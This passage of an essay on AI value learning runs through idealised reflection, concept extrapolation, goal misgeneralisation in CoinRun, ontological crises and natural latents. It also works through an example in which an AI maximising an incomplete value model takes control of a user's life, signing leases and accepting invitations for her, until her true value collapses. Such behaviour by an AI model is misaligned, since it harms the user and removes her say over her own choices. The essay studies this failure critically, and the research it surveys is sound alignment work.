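Sobel defends idealising in general, but in 1994 he raised a well-known objection to the idea of a fully informed self, and Connie Rosati developed a related one the following year. Both doubted that a single mind could take in all the lives a person might lead and compare them fairly.

Suppose Mara could become a marine biologist, join a convent or raise five children. Written reports might not tell her enough about these lives, because some things are hard to understand without experiencing them. But experiencing a life also changes the person who judges it. Mara might find the convent's silence rich after ten years of living there, but unbearable after ten years at sea with a noisy research crew. Her idealised self has to judge the convent with some temperament, and the facts about the convent don't determine which one.

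Some experiences also require ignorance of other lives. Nobody who remembers forty other lives could have the experience of a woman who grows up in a remote village and never considers leaving. The idealised Mara could perhaps forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But her ranking of the lives would still depend on her temperament, since a cautious Mara and an adventurous one could rank them differently even with identical memories.

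In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that a being with literally full information would resemble a human at all. He imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal beyond saying that it is a bit like happiness and mentioning abstract jazz. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

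By assumption, Carlsmith would agree with the better-informed version of himself if he went through the same process. But you could also add knowledge and intelligence to an ant until it became a godlike being, and it would be strange to say that the ant had really wanted whatever that being wants. It is hard to say why the human case should be different.

These objections are strongest against full information, which an AI rarely needs. To decide whether Mara would enjoy a weekend at the coast, it might need only to imagine her knowing the weather forecast and some news about her friend, which is easy to do. The better-informed Mara is harder to specify when a decision affects more of her life. An AI that planned her next forty years would need something close to the comparison that Sobel and Rosati thought impossible. More time to think might not solve this. The modelled person in Christiano's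 design has centuries, but she must still judge with whatever temperament she has by the end of them.

### Two routes to opposite views of grief

Suppose Mara's brother died three years ago, and some mornings she can still hardly get out of bed. A new treatment would remove the pain and leave her memories intact. Before suggesting it, her AI models what she would think after careful reflection. It models two courses of reflection, with the same material in a different order.

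In one case, Mara starts by reading what bereaved people have written about love and loss. She comes to see missing her brother as a way of continuing to love him. When she later learns what long grief does to sleep, health and friendships, she keeps her grief because she thinks it is worth the damage.

In the other, she learns about the damage first. She meets people who are glad they had the treatment, and she comes to see grief as an injury that medicine can heal. When she later reads that grief is a form of love, she thinks people say this to make their pain bearable, and she takes the treatment.

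A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose Mara's view is a number from −1 (take the treatment) to +1 (keep her grief), starting at 0. Each set of arguments moves her view by 0.6, or by 0.3 if it goes against what she already thinks. If she hears about love first, her view moves to +0.6 and then back to +0.3. If she hears about the damage first, it ends at −0.3.

If she goes through everything again in the same order, she ends up at +0.6 on one route and −0.6 on the other, so further reflection widens the gap.

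Small differences in her starting view can matter just as much. Suppose she hears both sets of arguments at once and discounts whichever set goes against that view. If she starts at +0.01, she ends at 0.01 + 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.31. If she starts at −0.01, she ends at −0.31, so even how well she slept the night before might change the result.

Order wouldn't matter if Mara were only learning facts and reasoned perfectly about probabilities. She would multiply her odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and multiplication gives the same answer in any order. The two Maras reach different conclusions because the arguments each one hears early change how much weight she gives the later ones.

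These numbers are invented. We don't know how often this would happen, because nobody has put a person through two complete courses of idealised reflection. But people do acquire many of their values by accident. Carlsmith describes meeting someone who loves the Stoics, moving to another state with her, reading Seneca and making friends among libertarians. Yudkowsky accepts that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might affect the outcome of his proposal. He says he started thinking about extrapolated volition because of a science fiction novel.

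Someone who expects convergence could reply that a fully idealised Mara would know about the effect of order and correct for it. She would see that she could easily have reached the opposite view, and this should make her less sure of her own. But she needs a way to make the correction. Averaging the two results gives 0, which leaves her undecided. If she decides that people should always consider health before poetry, she has already taken a position on what matters.

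Carlsmith makes a more general point against convergence. Many philosophers who favour idealising believe that you can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If they are right, a fully informed person still has to decide how to settle conflicts between her values, and how far to trust a neat principle over a strong intuition. Scientists can justify preferring simple theories if simple theories tend to be true, but she can't justify preferring neat principles in that way if there is no truth about value apart from her idealised conclusions.

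### Reasonable steps to a terrible conclusion

Even if every way of extrapolating a person's values gave the same result, that result might be bad. Armstrong has imagined this happening to himself. He begins by wanting to be more altruistic, so he comes to value all humans equally. He then sees no good reason to value humans above other animals. Next he finds the boundary of sentience arbitrary and extends his concern to all living things, and then he finds the boundary of life arbitrary and extends his concern to rocks. Because animals keep eating each other and damaging the rocks, he decides that the most moral thing he can do is to destroy all life and preserve everything else.

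Each version of Armstrong approves of the next one, so a process that checks only whether each step seems reasonable and whether the final values are stable could accept the result. Armstrong thinks this is a reason to distrust extrapolation, even of his own values, and he prefers to extend the values people already have.

Shock is an unreliable guide to whether an extrapolation has gone wrong. This weakens the obvious safeguard of showing the last Armstrong to the first one, who would presumably be appalled. Yudkowsky raises the problem when he considers a similar check, in which a "Last Judge" would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. An American of 1800 would be horrified by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who rejected every shocking outcome would therefore block moral progress as well as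 moral collapse.

It is also hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. He may think of it as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would think it had enlightened him, so it is unclear whether his idealised self should read it.

It would be suspicious if the same technique could have persuaded him of anything at all, but this is an imperfect test for brainwashing. People become attached to their home towns in much the same way wherever they grow up, and few would call that brainwashing. The test would also miss the novel, which might work only because of its content.

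### Why should Mara obey her idealised self?

In his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should prefer idealised desires to actual ones. He compares a desire to a watch. You put in a new battery because you want the watch to show the right time, and the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch made it three o'clock by showing three, there would be no point in repairing it, because whatever it showed would be correct.

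Enoch thinks full-information theorists face the same problem. They say a person's desires make things good for her and don't merely help her discover what is good. But if so, it isn't clear what an improved set of desires would be more accurate about. Using people's actual desires would be simpler, but it would imply that getting an empty box is good for Fred.

Sobel replies that people can be accurate or inaccurate about what each option would really be like. When we test which ice cream someone likes best, we clear her palate between flavours and vary the tasting order. We do this so that her preference is about the ice cream and not the toothpaste she used that morning, not because we think one flavour is objectively the best. Similarly, even if being red depends entirely on how things look to people, it makes sense to look at them in good light.

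Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose idealisation just to get the answers they already believed. It is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so idealisation would be a poor way to guarantee those answers. Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply works well when a person has false beliefs about the options. If Mara wrongly thinks the treatment would erase her brother's face from her memory, she is refusing something the treatment wouldn't do. But both reflective Maras know exactly what life would be like with and without grief, and they still disagree, so the AI has no reason based on accuracy to follow one over the other.

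Carlsmith thinks that many people find idealisation attractive because they think of cases like Fred's, where someone is only mistaken about how to get what he wants. An AI with a utility function written into its program could gain knowledge without any change in its goals, because anyone could read the goals off the program. Humans have no utility function written down in this way, and idealisation has to produce a consistent set of values from their conflicting ones. The consistent set doesn't exist until the process ends, so nobody can use it to check whether the process preserved a person's values.

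Carlsmith concludes that we should treat our idealised selves as advisers whom we can choose to follow or ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject such a self. Even if he knew what he would become under certain conditions, he would still have to decide what to do about it.

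Enoch's objection is weaker against designers who make no claim about what goodness is. He concedes that it doesn't defeat philosophers who admit they are revising our ordinary idea of value. A designer can likewise propose idealised values as a practical standard because they avoid many of the mistakes people make. But Mara could reasonably ask why she should accept the designer's method of idealising, since another method might give a different answer about her brother.

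### What to do when the routes diverge

Yudkowsky proposes that when a person's volition is too chaotic to predict, an AI should leave the question open and ask a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. Mara's AI would then do nothing about her grief except perhaps tell her that the treatment exists. This protects her from a confident mistake, but if she grieves for another ten years while the question stays open, she will have lived as though the answer were to keep her grief.

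Yudkowsky would also give more weight to a distant self's objections than to its requests. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably wise future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, if most idealised versions of Mara would bitterly regret losing their memories of her brother, her AI should avoid any treatment that might erase those memories.

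In the same paper, however, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about how much agreement an action needs should not be fixed in the AI's starting design. He worried that the rules would make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

A related approach is to act only on what the different routes agree about. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being destroyed by a paperclip-making machine but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop the machine but not act on the toppings. The two reflective Maras disagree about the treatment, but both might want the AI to ask before arranging it and to keep her brother's letters safe. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now.

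The amount of agreement between the routes depends on which ones the designers include. Armstrong's final self would not even agree that living things should survive. The designers could exclude his route, but they would need a reason, and rejecting it because it ends badly relies on a judgment they had hoped to get from the process. Arbital warns against redefining the process until it gives acceptable results. After a dozen attempts, the designers would probably accept the first version whose remaining flaws they couldn't see.

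Voting among the idealised selves may not produce an answer either. Suppose the treatment can remove Mara's grief completely or just ease it, and three idealised Maras rank the options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara who values loyalty | Keep it | Ease it | Remove it |
| Mara who values balance | Ease it | Remove it | Keep it |
| Mara who dislikes half-measures | Remove it | Keep it | Ease it |

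Two of the three prefer keeping the grief to easing it, two prefer easing it to removing it, and two prefer removing it to keeping it. Whichever option the AI chooses, a majority would prefer another. Other voting rules can break the deadlock, but someone has to choose which rule to use.

The real Mara could choose how the AI idealises her. Yudkowsky's definition already requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. Mara might tell it to consult the person she is on a calm morning, and to ignore any argument she couldn't follow herself. This respects her wish to control her own life. But Carlsmith points out that people can be as divided about procedures as about everything else. A wish about procedure is also another wish, so it isn't obvious why it should take priority over her love for her brother.

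Mara could also choose the wrong procedure. Letting an idealised Mara choose it would be circular, because a procedure that brainwashed her would also make her approve of it. More checking doesn't clearly help, because no amount is obviously enough. If ten copies of her reviewed each step for a thousand years, someone could still ask for a hundred copies and a million years.

The system could also show the real Mara several idealised selves and let her choose which one to trust, much as she might appoint a trustee. She would choose with the limited knowledge that idealisation was meant to overcome, but every candidate would be well informed, so her ignorance could do less harm than if she chose the treatment directly. She would also still be making the decision herself.

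Finally, there may be several good answers. Yudkowsky does not mind if his process could have more than one stable endpoint, as long as people would be happy living with the result. Carlsmith sees the appeal of tolerating some vagueness, just as we accept that some people are bald without being able to say exactly how few hairs a bald person has. This attitude is sensible if one idealised version of Mara would live in a city and another by the sea, and Mara would enjoy either.

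It is less reassuring about her grief, because each reflective version of Mara thinks the other has lost something important. A person with firm convictions also risks more by deferring to an unpredictable process than someone who is unsure what she values. If the AI counts both endpoints as equally good, it may show Mara the medical evidence first because she would be easier to please without her grief, just as it had a reason to question her late in the evening.

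## Can a person's known values be extended to situations they never met?

An AI that works with Mara's current values can avoid choosing between idealised versions of her, but it still has to apply those values to outcomes she has never encountered. Nearly all its evidence comes from ordinary life, such as her train tickets, messages and evenings with friends, while a powerful AI could bring about situations that nobody has lived through.

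Suppose a company offers Mara a companion program. It talks to her every evening, remembers everything she tells it and makes her laugh. It never needs a lift to the hospital, and it can't decide to spend its evenings with someone else. Does an evening with it count as time with a friend?

Everyone Mara has called a friend has been good company, and has also had a life of their own and troubles she could help with. Because these features have always come together, the AI could have learned either that she values good company or that she values a bond between two people who need each other. Both readings predict every choice she has made, but they have different implications for the companion. Even a perfect theory of her mistakes would not tell the AI which reading is right, and neither would another year of the same life.

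### When a concept comes apart

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept past that breakdown. Physicists have often had to do this. Their concept of energy changed with relativity but is recognisably the same. Temperature split into two concepts, a quantity in physics and the feeling of warmth. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real counterpart in modern physics.

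Armstrong's toy formalism describes a model by its features F, the environments E in which it works, and a rule Q that gives the probability of some features when others are known. In the simplest model of a gas, the features include pressure, volume and temperature, and Q says how they are related. A better model adds the size of the molecules, so two gases that looked identical can now behave differently. A map q takes each situation in the new model back to the old one by forgetting the added features. If R is a goal in the old model, its replacement R* has to agree with it wherever the old model applied:

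R*(e) = R(q(e)), for every situation e that the old model covered

Many different goals can pass this test. Mara's AI might begin with a single feature, "friend", and later replace it with two, "good company" and "mutual need". A goal that counts evenings of good company and one that counts evenings of mutual need both satisfy the equation for her whole past. The old model doesn't cover the companion program, so the equation doesn't constrain how a goal values it, and the two goals can disagree. When two natural replacements disagree like this, the goal has splintered.

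The word "natural" matters because any new feature allows absurd replacements, such as valuing friends only until next Tuesday. Armstrong excludes these by preferring simple goals, but he has no exact rule for what counts as simple enough. He told AXRP he was unsure whether the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. The formalism is so general that he can easily construct cases where extrapolation works and cases where it fails.

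An AI also has to discover which features can occur separately. In Armstrong's example, each image shows either a handwritten 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the images by any of hundreds of features, including the upper-left curve of the top 0. If it then sees many images with a 0 above a 1, it can work out that the top and bottom digits are the features to separate, although nobody has told it how to label the new images. Similarly, reading about companion programs could teach Mara's AI that company and mutual need can occur separately, before it knows what she thinks of those programs.

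### Acting on several readings at once

Once the AI has found the two readings, it can ask Mara which is right, or it can look for a plan that does reasonably well on both. Armstrong suggests combining them so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose the AI is comparing two plans for her evenings:

| Plan | Score for good company | Score for mutual need | Average | Sum of logarithms |
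|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion every evening | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | −2.30 |
| Companion on some evenings, friends on others | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.39 |

The plan with the companion every evening does best when the scores are averaged. The mixed plan does best when logarithms of the scores are used, because these heavily penalise a score close to zero on either reading.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that some readings of a person's values leave no room for compromise. One reading of Filan's values could be that he always wants a high bank balance. Another could be that he wants a high balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Both fit his behaviour so far, but once the record reaches that length, any change in his balance that is better on one reading is worse on the other. Since the world always contains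 something new, anyone can invent endless pairs like this.

Armstrong replied that a real wish to reverse course would leave some trace in what Filan says or does, so the AI should ignore reversals that have no evidence behind them. This resolves the bank balance example, but it doesn't help if the readings of Mara's values conflict for a good reason. If she would regard the companion as a betrayal of her friends, every evening with it is a gain on one reading and a loss on the other. Armstrong accepts that his method works badly for directly opposed values and calls it a placeholder.

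The AI could ask Mara instead, but she may not have an answer yet. Armstrong distinguishes between a preference the AI doesn't know in enough detail and one the person has never settled. The AI can learn about the first kind by asking more questions. If Mara has never settled the matter, the way the AI asks could determine what she comes to think.

Armstrong's favourite example of extending values well is the history of "all men are created equal". The men who wrote it did not intend to give women the vote, but he sees a fairly direct line from their words to the suffragettes. The example shows that people can extend a value a long way without disaster. However, we judge this extension a success by the values we ended up with, and an AI has to choose an extension before anyone can look back on it. Armstrong concedes that what counts as extrapolating well is itself a value judgment.

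### CoinRun

Researchers have tested concept extrapolation on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges monsters and pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and usually ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as pursuing the coin throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

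*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to solve the problem without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. The program used, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. After ordinary training, the ACE agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and recorded what it saw. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin.

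The researchers then built two versions of the agent. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other version, ACE presented two images, each of which scored highly under one candidate, so that a human could pick the right one. The agent then practised using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
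|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent with standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than a program that ignores the coin, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters. In one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin. A person's answer to one well-chosen question clearly improved the agent's behavior.

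The claim in the paper's title to have solved goal misgeneralisation is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how many of the misses came from lack of skill. ACE's own developers produced the results, the algorithm is proprietary, and the paper covers one game with two plausible goals. ACE also needed to see levels in which the coin had moved, whereas Mara's AI might have to choose before it has seen anything comparable.

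Other methods change the training. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training that aims to limit the agent's worst regret, which gives weight to rare levels where pursuing the wrong goal would lose a lot of reward. All these methods need the true reward in at least some levels where the two goals differ. A designer can arrange this in a game by moving the coin, but it would be hard to arrange for Mara, who would have to live with a companion program for ten years and report back.

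In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether its trainers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the agent could not have learned which from its training.

### Inferring values from other values

People can show or state their attitudes to only a small share of the outcomes they care about, so an AI has to predict the rest. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. In an example like his, Mara has never found a scorpion in her bedroom, but other people can tell without asking that she wouldn't want one there.

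Statistics can extend a person's known values to new situations in some areas. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band because millions of other people have listened to it. But there are no such records for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. De Font-Reaulx argues that we can still predict people's attitudes to these because people have reasons for their values. Someone wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu, and she dislikes scorpions because she wants to stay healthy. An AI that knows a person's basic values and her beliefs about causes can therefore work out how she would value something new.

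His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the other outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs. If failing to get x counts as 0, this is V(x) × [P(x if o happens) − P(x if it doesn't)].

The formula easily settles the case of the scorpion, which threatens things Mara wants and offers her nothing. The companion program is harder. Suppose she doesn't value it for itself. She values being free of loneliness at 10 and thinks the companion would raise her chance of it from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 3. She values keeping her close friends at 12, not counting the loneliness they spare her, and thinks the companion would lower her chance of keeping them from 0.8 to 0.5, a loss of 3.6. The total is −0.6, so the AI should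 conclude that she doesn't want the companion. If she valued keeping her friends at 8 instead, the loss would be 2.4 and the total +0.6, so the AI should order it.

So the answer depends on how much of one value Mara would give up for another, which she may never have decided. The AI can use the links between her values to infer which considerations matter, but not how to weigh them when they conflict. De Font-Reaulx's argument is most convincing about catastrophes, which would damage nearly everything people care about. An AI with only a rough model of Mara's values could still infer that she opposes a plague.

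The AI also has to learn the links, and it can get them wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had treated a means as an end. Mara's AI could make the same mistake by filling her calendar with people she sees only for work. It could also make the opposite mistake and treat her friends only as a cure for loneliness, which the companion could provide just as well. The AI could ask her why she sees them, but her explanation might be wrong.

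De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about false beliefs. His example is a person who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. If Mara wrongly believed that the companion would have no effect on her friendships, the formula would give the companion a value of +3. The AI could act on that figure or correct her belief first, and choosing between them again raises the problem of idealising her.

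### When the AI's picture of the world changes

So far the AI has kept the concept of a friend and has only had to decide how far it reaches. A more radical change in its model of the world could remove the concept altogether. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal refers to something that its new model may not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. (An ontology, in this sense, is the set of things and states that a model recognises.)

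De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model into the old one. If U is the agent's utility function and φ is a map from new states to old states, the agent can score a new state s by U(φ(s)). With good maps, the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get almost the same answer as if it had made the prediction in the model it started with. Both models should also predict the same sensations. His program searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that minimizes the total mismatch.

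He tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five positions. In the best result from ten runs, the program matched the two ends correctly and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The goal therefore stayed the same, with a score of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for every other position.

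The end of a corridor is easy to recognise. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new middle position a score of about 0.5. Once an AI can predict Mara's choices, her sense of control over her life may be more like this case. A map based on similarity might record that she is half in control, when she would want to know who was really deciding.

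De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since many people have managed to do so.

### Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

Even if an AI could translate perfectly between its old and new models of the world, it might still be unable to translate from Mara's model. John Wentworth, who studies how minds form concepts, describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they infer rather than sense directly, such as whether a friend is happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. Like Hibbard with his dogs, Mara wants her friend to be happy, not just to seem happy. But the "friend" and the "happiness" she cares about are parts of her own model of the world.

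Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. Mara might similarly want her dead brother to be at peace. If the AI uses her model of the world, it inherits her mistakes and will predict badly. If it uses its own, more accurate model, her wish may not refer to anything in that model. The AI could keep her brother's letters safe and tend his grave, but she might say this was for her sake, not his.

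Showing people possible futures to rank, as Hibbard's design does, doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of different worlds, some of which contain a genocide in a distant country. He ranks a world low if he sees mass graves in a news report, but he misses the killing in other worlds because no picture shows it. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news. His behaviour wouldn't correct this conclusion, because he also cares about people his choices will never affect.

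Wentworth thinks there is hope in some cases. Trees are similar enough that examining one helps anyone predict what the next will be like, so even an alien would have a reason to form the concept. If friendship is a pattern of this kind, the AI might find it in the world without using Mara's model.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when such a translation is certain to work. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything the two sets have in common. Alice can be sure that hers can be translated from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers can also be worked out from either set of observations alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so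 you can measure it in either, and once you know it, knowing the details of one part doesn't help you predict the other. The proof also covers approximate cases.

Friendship might partly qualify, since you could probably tell from any month of Mara's messages who her close friends are. But two months of messages with the same friend also share running jokes and old quarrels, which "close friend" doesn't account for. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observations have no suitable latent variable. Their theorem also assumes that both agents predict the shared observations equally well, whereas an AI would be useful to Mara partly because it could predict things she couldn't.

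*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes research on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely considering friendship or loyalty. Commenters doubted that some everyday concepts would qualify as natural latents. For example, chairs may have little in common except that one person can sit on them, and honesty may make sense only between those who communicate with each other. People who set traps for ants don't think of themselves as lying to them, and one commenter wondered why a superintelligent AI would see humans differently.

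### Do AI systems form concepts like ours?

Some researchers hope that AI systems will learn human concepts, though nothing guarantees it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that AI models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve because they are all approaching the same statistical picture of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models, and even with the human brain, "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

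Others have questioned how to measure convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues estimated how similar two models would look by chance and corrected for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), after this correction, similarity between the overall layouts of models' representations mostly stopped rising with model size. Larger models' representations still matched more closely on which items are near neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this as a sign that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious, because larger models have more opportunities to match by chance.

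*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers of a network. It concludes that overall convergence is still an open question.

Agreement about neighbours would give Mara's AI only part of what it needs. Two models could both place the companion program close to "friend" but differ on whether it is close enough to replace one. That depends on distance, and Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement about distances.

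A language model can write a sensible paragraph about why a companion program isn't a real friend without sharing our concept of a friend. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. If a model misunderstands a concept in ways that no person would, it can pass the same exam without grasping the concept.

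Even if the AI has the right concept, its goal must also refer to that concept. Armstrong imagines training an AI on videos of happy people. The goal that best fits the training is to produce more such videos, since the videos are all the AI has seen. But he thinks actual human happiness would be among the next-best candidates, far ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, and that an AI with a good model of the world could find it fairly easily. He strongly believes this but says he hasn't proved it.

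## How does a small error in the value model become an extreme choice?

Suppose Mara's AI has correctly learned what comfort and friendship mean to her, but its value model omits her third value, control over her own life, because her booking and payment records don't show who made each decision. The AI could do her a lot of good by using this model to make a few small improvements, but if it maximised the model's score as hard as it could, she might end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

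### Three goods and one omission

Imagine that Mara has 3 units each of comfort, friendship and control, and that the AI can convert any of these into another, one for one. It might trade control for comfort by signing a long lease on a better flat without asking her, or control for friendship by filling her weekends with invitations it accepts on her behalf. The value model adds the square roots of comfort and friendship, so each extra unit of either counts for a little less than the one before. Her present life scores √3 + √3 ≈ 3.46. The AI can raise this score by taking control away from her and converting it equally into comfort and friendship.

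The table tracks the AI's choices to the end under two assumptions about what Mara really values. Her true value could be the sum of the square roots of the amounts of all three goods, or it could be the three amounts multiplied together. If it is the product, a life that entirely lacks one of the goods is worth nothing to her.

| Comfort | Friendship | Control | Value model's score | True value if roots add up | True value if goods multiply |
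|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 |

The score rises at every step while her true value falls. If her true value is the sum of the roots, losing the first unit of control lowers it by only 0.04, which she might not notice, but losing the last lowers it by 0.76. If it is the product of the goods, it ends at zero. If she cared only about the total number of units, her true value would be 9 in every row, and the omission would be harmless.

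Control stops at zero in this table, where Mara makes no decisions, but in life it might go lower. The AI could commit her to debts and promises that she will spend years fulfilling. Suppose each unit of control counts in full, so her true value is √comfort + √friendship + control, which starts at 6.46. An AI that drives control down to −100 has 109 units to divide between comfort and friendship. Its score is then 14.8, while her true value is about −85. If it can drive control down to −1,000, its score is 44.9 and her true value is about −955.

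The AI gains less and less from this. Converting one unit of control adds about 0.28 to the score at the start, but only 0.07 by −100. The gain never reaches zero, though, and the value model assigns no penalty to losing control, so the AI has no reason to stop. The damage therefore depends on how Mara's values fit together and how far the AI can take the conversion. An assistant that can only book trains, for example, could not get anywhere near −100.

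A flawed value model can also look excellent for the first few months. If Mara had started with 1 unit of comfort, 2 of friendship and 6 of control, and her true value were the sum of the square roots of these amounts, it would have risen from 4.86 to 5.20 in those months as the AI converted the first three units of control. Converting the other three would then have lowered it to 4.24.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

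*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about omissions like this one. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of the features. The machine then changes the world step by step to score higher on that goal, until it reaches the highest score available or keeps raising the score without limit.

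If the machine reaches a final state, every feature omitted from its goal will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could still convert a little more of that feature into something the goal includes. This is why Mara's control ends at 0 in the table.

A low level of one feature need not be a disaster, as the harmless case shows. The main theorem identifies when it will be. Choose any level of value u, however terrible. Optimising the incomplete goal will eventually leave the person at u or below if two conditions hold:

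- For every level of value, the states that are possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, a machine could pursue some incomplete goal forever while regularly returning the person to an acceptable level.

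The version of Mara whose control can go below zero fits the theorem. Each unit of control she loses takes 1 from her total value and gives her less in return than the unit before, so pushing further always makes her worse off, with no lower limit. If she cares only about the total, and any of the goods can go below zero, the compactness condition fails. The AI can exchange control for comfort forever and still leave her with a total of 9.

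Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the program only the first two, which are easier to measure. The site improves for a while, levels off and then gets worse. It eventually gets worse whichever two of the four features the program is given.

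The theorem doesn't show how soon the harm will arrive. It also assumes that the goal ignores a feature completely and that nobody changes the goal. If the machine could hold every omitted feature at its present level, its gains would be real. Mara's AI would keep control at 3 and look only for better mixtures of comfort and friendship. To do this, though, it would have to protect features that its designers had forgotten to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that regular updates from the person can help, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

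### Goodhart's law at the extremes

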